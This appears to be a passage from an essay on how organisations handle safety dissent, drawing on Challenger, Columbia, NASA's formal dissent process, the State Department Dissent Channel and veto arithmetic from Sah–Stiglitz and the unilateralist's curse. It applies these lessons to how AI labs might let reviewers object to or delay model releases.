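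On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement for them, and had the request to the military cancelled.

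The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but they couldn't get the pictures without first showing that it was. The board described them as "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", which was almost exactly what Boisjoly had complained of 17 years earlier.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and reminding his colleagues of safety posters that told staff to speak up. He didn't send it to the managers because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Detert and Edmondson found an unwritten rule against doing this in other organizations. The board described the safety staff at the meetings as "present but passive". Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

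Some managers had believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. The board later concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early, it could perhaps have sent another shuttle to rescue the crew, at great risk. Believing there is no remedy can be a bad reason not to investigate, because people rarely look hard for a remedy until they know they need one.

### Normalisation of deviance

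The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the first accident for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She attributed the accident to the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to accept something it would once have treated as a warning. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

According to the design, hot gas should not have damaged the O-rings at all. When engineers first found damage, they studied it and decided there was enough margin to fly. They then came to expect such damage, and judged the next case by what they had already seen instead of by the original design. Each decision looked reasonable, but together they greatly increased the damage engineers would accept.

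The same thing happened with foam. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, yet the Columbia board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Because those shuttles had come home, managers had started to treat foam mainly as a repair job between flights.

Safe returns by flights with O-ring damage were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each such flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 75% chance that seven in a row returned safely.

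The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies, thought Vaughan had made too much of culture and too little of power. Thiokol's engineers objected to a freezing launch rather than coming to see it as normal, but people with more authority and a large customer to please overruled them. Another criticism is that "deviance" is easy to recognise after an accident. Engineers on every complicated project accept some flaws, and most of these never hurt anyone and are rarely studied.

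The two explanations imply different remedies. If power was the problem, NASA needed engineers whom a project manager could not overrule. If Vaughan is right, those engineers might have come to accept the damage like everyone else, and NASA needed outsiders who would compare it with the original design. The evidence supports both explanations to some extent, since the engineers who objected that night had helped to accept O-ring damage for years.

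OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack looks a little like what Vaughan describes, because staff kept testing after several odd incidents. But this happened over weeks, while the process Vaughan describes took years. If nobody at OpenAI had considered the incidents together, the problem was more a failure to notice a risk than a growing acceptance of a known one.

### NASA's answer

The Columbia board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, to control technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, alongside its project managers. A project manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement.

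When a space flight project puts people's lives at risk, NASA's rules require the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, the project manager to formally accept it, and the people who would face it, or their representatives, to consent.

NASA's rules also let everyone involved in a decision agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The memo goes to the managers one level up, who must notify the level above them. The dissenter can keep appealing as far as the head of NASA, and the decision becomes part of the project's records. If there is no time to write a memo first, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.

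This would have fixed the specific failure in the Challenger case, because news of the engineers' objection would have gone two levels up whether or not their managers thought it important. It would also have given Rocha a proper way to go over his boss's head, though it is less certain that he would have used it.

NASA's chief engineer and its top safety official tested the new approach in June 2006, when they recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The public also knew who disagreed and why. The two officials did not fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right about the odds.

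In 2024 Boeing believed that its Starliner capsule could safely bring two astronauts home despite faulty thrusters. NASA was not convinced and brought it back empty, without requiring the doubters to prove that it would fail. The capsule landed safely, and the astronauts waited months for another spacecraft.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Diplomats have no test that can settle whether a foreign policy is wise. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the US State Department created the Dissent Channel, which lets American employees who disagree with an important policy write to senior leaders without their boss's approval.

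The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* assigns the replies to the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff. The staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a full answer within 30 to 60. The secretary and other top officials receive copies. The department forbids reprisals, and anyone who retaliates can face discipline.

The ban on retaliation has not always protected dissenters. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a cable in which 20 American officials condemned their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and Blood lost his post. In 2017 about 1,000 State Department employees signed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Trump's spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

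Nobody publishes a count of how often diplomats' dissent messages have changed policy, but the well-known ones mostly failed. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In the early 1990s, diplomats objected to American inaction in Bosnia. NATO eventually intervened, but by then the massacre at Srebrenica had increased political support for intervention. The true success rate may be higher than these examples suggest, because people tend to leak a message after losing the argument, while one that changes policy may stay secret.

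The historian Hannah Gurman argues in *The Dissent Papers* (2012) that the State Department's Dissent Channel helped the department contain dissent as well as hear it. Employees who have an official place to object may be less likely to resign or talk to the press. A lab's executives might like a dissent procedure for the same reason, so having one is poor evidence that they listen to objections.

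On 13 July 2021, 23 employees at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and that the evacuation needed to move faster. The Taliban took the city 33 days later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message, replied to it and taken it into account, but the evacuation was still chaotic. The normal limit for a reply is 60 working days, so a reply within the limit could have come nearly two months after the city fell.

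| Procedure | When staff can use it | Who answers | Normal time limit | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Before managers finalise a document | The manager responsible for the document | Before the document is final | People who handle the document, and sometimes the public |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | After the agency adopts a position | A senior manager advised by a panel, then the executive director or commissioners | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal | Staff, and the public if managers agree |
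| NASA formal dissent | When someone disputes a decision | Managers one level up, then higher on appeal | As fast as the decision requires | Managers two levels up |
| Dissent Channel | When someone disputes an important policy | Policy Planning Staff | 60 working days | The secretary and other top officials |

### What an AI lab could copy

A frontier lab is more like NASA than like a nuclear plant. A plant's owner needs a licence from the NRC, which can refuse one or order the reactor to shut down. NASA judges the safety of its own missions, just as OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models, and the labs don't need a licence from a US regulator to release a model. NASA's history is a warning against relying on internal reform alone. After Challenger it created a new safety office at headquarters, but 17 years later its safety staff stayed quiet in the meetings about Columbia's wing.

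A lab could adopt the procedures without a licensing regulator, but an employee who lost the final appeal would have no outside body to turn to that could block a release. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants therefore implies that labs need more than better habits. Much of plant operators' caution comes from knowing that an outsider can close the plant, and a lab can't create that outside threat on its own.

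The missing failure records are a serious obstacle. An NRC panel can compare a reactor part with written standards and decades of operating experience. A lab's panel may have to judge an ability that no earlier model had, against a standard that executives wrote that month, as OpenAI did with Astra. A long run of safe releases would also be weak evidence of safety. If each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, a lab would still have about a 60% chance of completing 50 releases without a catastrophe.

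This makes the burden of proof more important for labs. Engineers with good records can sometimes prove that a launch is unsafe, although Thiokol's could not do it in one evening, but someone who finds a strange result in a new kind of model can almost never prove that the model is dangerous. A lab that waits for proof of danger will therefore overrule nearly every early warning, whether or not the warning is correct. Demanding proof of safety might prevent a lab from ever releasing anything, because nobody can prove that a new model is harmless. A workable rule would be to decide in advance what evidence each release needs and to treat any missing evidence as a reason to wait.

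Competition gives lab executives an argument that NASA's managers did not have. NASA was under pressure to hurry before Columbia's last flight, because it was working towards a fixed date for a space station milestone. But nobody at NASA could argue that a careless rival would fly the mission if NASA delayed it. Daniel can make a similar argument about releasing a model. The NRC's written summary suggests a way to handle this. A panel would decide only whether Ruth's test was too weak, and executives would then weigh what rivals might do in a separate document. They could still release the model, but they could not use a theory about competitors to avoid admitting that the test was poor.

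Labs would have to work much faster than the NRC. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, two days after confirming its Critical rating, and a 27-week review would have ended the following March. A lab could use a smaller version of the process. Ruth and her manager would write a joint memo in two days, as NASA's dissenters do. Three reviewers who had not worked on the test would then have eight working days to investigate, and whoever approved the release would have to reply in writing before doing so. This would take 24 working days of the reviewers' time and delay the launch by at most two weeks, even if the lab had nothing else left to do. The lab could have more trouble finding three qualified people with no stake in the model than fitting the review into its schedule.

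NASA's requirement for consent doesn't transfer to AI labs. Astronauts know the danger and can refuse to fly. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are members of the public who have never heard of the test, and a chief executive can't consent for them. This is one of the better arguments for giving governments a role in the decision, even if a lab's internal procedures are excellent.

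Secrecy need not stop a lab from publishing dissents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles classified information too, and it redacts parts of a file before releasing it. A lab could do the same, or give the full file to its outside auditor and publish only the number of dissents and their outcomes. Publication can also discourage dissent. When a House committee demanded the dissent cable from the Kabul embassy in 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected Congress to read it. He eventually let lawmakers see a version without the signers' names. The NRC lets employees ask for publication and for the removal of their names, though managers make the final decision about release. A lab that copied this would let the dissenter decide whether to ask for publication, and would need a good reason to refuse.

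## How many people should be able to stop a decision?

A panel of three reviewers like the NRC's would only write a report. A lab could instead let its reviewers stop a release, and require one, two or three objections to do so. The lab will hold back many safe models if one objection is enough, and will release many dangerous ones if all three reviewers have to object.

### Two kinds of mistake

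In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure combines the errors of individuals, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two simple structures. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a first reviewer approves it and then a second one does too. In a polyarchy, two reviewers work separately and either can approve it. The hierarchy rejects more bad projects than the polyarchy, but also more good ones.

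Suppose two reviewers each approve a project with probability p. In an earlier draft of the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) give the chance that the hierarchy accepts it as p², because both reviewers must approve. In the polyarchy, the second reviewer sees the project only if the first rejects it, so the chance of acceptance is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the reviewers disagree. The two structures therefore differ only in how they treat mixed reviews.

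Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees of any size. Their formula counts approvals, but it works equally well for objections. If each of n reviewers independently objects with probability q, and k objections are enough to stop a release, then:

chance of a stop = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Priya each object to a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. If one objection is enough to stop a model, a dangerous one gets through only when none of the three objects, so the lab stops 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, of dangerous models. If two objections are required, the lab stops (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³, or 78.4%, of them.

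| Objections needed | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One (a single veto) | 97.3% | 48.8% |
| Two (a majority) | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| Three (all of them) | 34.3% | 0.8% |

Letting any one reviewer veto a model stops nearly every dangerous model, but it also stops almost half of the safe ones, even though each reviewer wrongly objects to only one safe model in five.

### What a missed danger has to cost

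To choose a rule, the lab also needs to know how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 5% of models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe.

- With a single veto, the lab misses 1.35 dangerous models on average and needlessly stops 463.6 safe ones.
- With a majority, it misses 10.8 dangerous models and needlessly stops 98.8 safe ones.

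The single veto catches 9.45 more dangerous models than majority rule but causes 364.8 more needless stops. That is 38.6 needless stops for each extra dangerous model caught, so the single veto is better only if a missed danger is more than about 39 times as bad as a needless stop. By the same method, majority rule is better than requiring all three objections once a missed danger is about four times as bad. Majority rule is therefore the best of the three when a missed danger is between about 4 and 39 times as bad as a needless stop. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient.

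Catastrophic models are presumably much rarer than one in 20, so the ratio would have to be higher than 39. If only one model in 1,000 is that dangerous, the threshold rises to about 2,000. Someone who argues for a single veto therefore has to estimate how likely the disaster is as well as how bad it would be. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it sees are worse. A lab whose models are becoming more dangerous should thus make them easier to stop.

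On these figures, when exactly one of the three reviewers objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is 9.45 ÷ (9.45 + 364.8), or 2.5%. That is lower than the 5% the lab started with, because the two approvals outweigh the objection. But this calculation is based only on the votes, so it doesn't apply if Ruth objects because of a fact the others never saw.

### Reviewers who second-guess their own veto

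A reviewer who knows this arithmetic may stop using the veto. Suppose Priya sees a worrying result under the single-veto rule. Her vote matters only if both colleagues approve, and in that case the model is probably safe. She will approve it against her own evidence unless she thinks a missed danger is worse than about 39 needless stops. With five reviewers, the chance that a lone objector is right falls to about 0.4%, so she has even more reason to approve.

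*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows this problem in a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. In the model, enlarging the jury can make it more likely to convict an innocent person, because jurors compensate for the strict rule by voting guilty more readily. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports some of the same behavior in real people. In mock juries of three or six, a large fraction of people voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence.

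*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies that the result changes if the model allows mistrials or lets jurors talk to one another. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity beats every other rule. Reviewers at a lab can talk to one another, and they can order another test instead of reaching a verdict, so the revised model probably fits them better than the original.

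Another remedy is to let people disagree without blocking a decision. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) recommend majority rule with veto power, under which members can vote no without using their veto. They prove that this is better than the usual unanimity rules. In a World Economic Forum article (2015), they reported that laboratory experiments strongly supported a similar rule, under which members can abstain without blocking a decision. At a lab, Priya could vote no when she had doubts and save her veto for a result that frightened her.

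### Reviewers who think alike or keep quiet

The 97.3% figure depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently, which Sah and Stiglitz state as an assumption. If three reviewers with the same training and the same test report always agree, the panel stops 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones under any voting rule, and adding a fourth reviewer like them changes nothing. If someone with independent evidence replaces one of the three, a panel where any member can veto stops 91% of dangerous models. A lab whose reviewers always agree would gain more by changing who sits on the panel, or what they look at, than by arguing about how many votes to require.

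Fear weakens the veto too. If the threat of reprisals cuts each reviewer's chance of objecting to a dangerous model from 0.7 to 0.4, a panel of three in which any one reviewer can veto catches 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, of dangerous models, the same share as a majority vote of unafraid reviewers. Even if fear reduces mistaken objections by the same proportion, the frightened panel still stops about 31% of safe models, compared with 10.4% for the unafraid majority.

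But fear weakens the other rules more. When reviewers are afraid, requiring a majority to object catches only 35% of dangerous models, and requiring all three to object catches 6%. So a lab that suspects its staff are afraid has a reason to act on fewer objections. However, a person who stops a launch alone is easier to blame than one who joins a majority. Letting a single reviewer stop a launch may therefore create the most fear, unless reviewers can veto without their colleagues learning who did.

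### A veto that only delays

Shorter stops make a single veto easier to justify. Suppose a needless stop lasts 20 weeks. With the earlier figures, a single veto is better than a majority vote only if missing a dangerous model is worse than losing about 770 weeks to delays. If each stop lasts two weeks instead, the threshold falls to about 77 weeks, provided that two weeks is enough time to find the danger.

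Suppose any one reviewer can hold a release for two weeks while investigators examine it, and the investigators always clear a safe model. Over 1,000 models, the lab loses about 930 weeks to needless holds. It loses nearly 2,000 if stopping a release takes a majority vote and each stop lasts 20 weeks. However, the two-week holds protect people only if the investigators can recognise dangerous models. They have to recognise at least 81% of the dangerous models they receive for the lab to catch as many as it would if a majority could stop releases outright.

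OpenAI once delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 so that outsiders could do some of this work. The delay was meant "to give people time to assess the properties of these models", according to a statement quoted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). A year after the delay, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it, which let the company keep control of the model while people used it.

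A delaying veto needs a limit, since a reviewer who can renew a two-week hold forever has a permanent veto. The lab could require new evidence or a second person's support for a second hold. Delays also do more harm in a race. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out that a project can lose value if competitors act first, and that reviewing it one person at a time makes this worse. Under a single veto, one-at-a-time review saves some work because the first objection ends the process, so the example takes about 2.4 reviews per model instead of three. But a safe model that passes has to wait for all three reviewers in turn, so a lab in a hurry should have them review it at the same time.

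### The unilateralist's curse

A veto works only if everyone who could release the model has to respect it. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be the most mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

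This can happen even when nobody is selfish. In their model, N people all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates a project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the project is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the typical error is about as large as the harm, p is about 16%, and the chance that someone acts is 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with 20.

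Competing labs are in this position. Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy of many firms as roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, because a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead at another. Suppose five labs each develop an equally dangerous model and have an independent panel like the one above. The chance that at least one lab releases its model is 13% (1 − 0.973⁵) if every lab uses a single veto, and 70% if every lab uses majority rule. If four labs use a single veto and the fifth relies on one reviewer, the chance is 37%, and most of that risk comes from the fifth lab.

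The curse also applies to people who can block something. If ten reviewers rather than three could each veto a release, they would stop 89% of safe models, because the most pessimistic reviewer would decide. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though national interests explain some of those vetoes. The math is the same whether each person can act alone or block alone, but the consequences often differ, because a lab can release a blocked model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

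Disclosure is similar to release when the information itself is dangerous. Suppose 20 employees know a method that would help someone build a weapon, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should see it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 64%, and once it is published, nobody can make it secret again.

### Sharing, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the curse. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and they may still disagree afterward. They also may not know who else could act, or sharing the evidence may itself be the action they are worried about.

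They can also give their own judgement less weight. Someone about to act alone should consider why nobody else has, just as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winning bid is an overestimate. In one version of the model, if four people are able to act, each should wait until the project looks about as good as a typical good project, instead of acting as soon as it looks better than doing nothing.

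*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational people would hold back anyway. In one example, 15 people can each publish a risky paper, and each person's impression of whether it would do good is right 75% of the time. A rational person with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time. That cuts the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99% to about 43%, which is still far too high. With a majority vote among the 15, the chance would be about 2%.

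The third remedy is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it. People can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a vote, or create a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

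Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act would leave out people who had decided the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier labs would have this bias, because it would exclude researchers who had refused to build frontier models or had resigned. A vote could also include the people the decision would affect, but most of them can't judge the technical evidence.

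Critics worry more about discouraging people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done some good by offsetting those pressures, but they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

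In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks existing institutions usually deal with the problem. For example, he says a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI falls under all three. This is a reason for caution about releasing a model, since there may be no later check to catch a mistake.

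This argument is weaker against reporting a danger. An employee who takes a concern to the board or a regulator leaves the decision to someone else, who can review the evidence and choose not to act, whereas an employee who publishes it makes the decision for everyone. An employee can therefore reasonably report a suspicion that most colleagues reject, but should want much better evidence before publishing it, especially if the document would also help someone copy the model.
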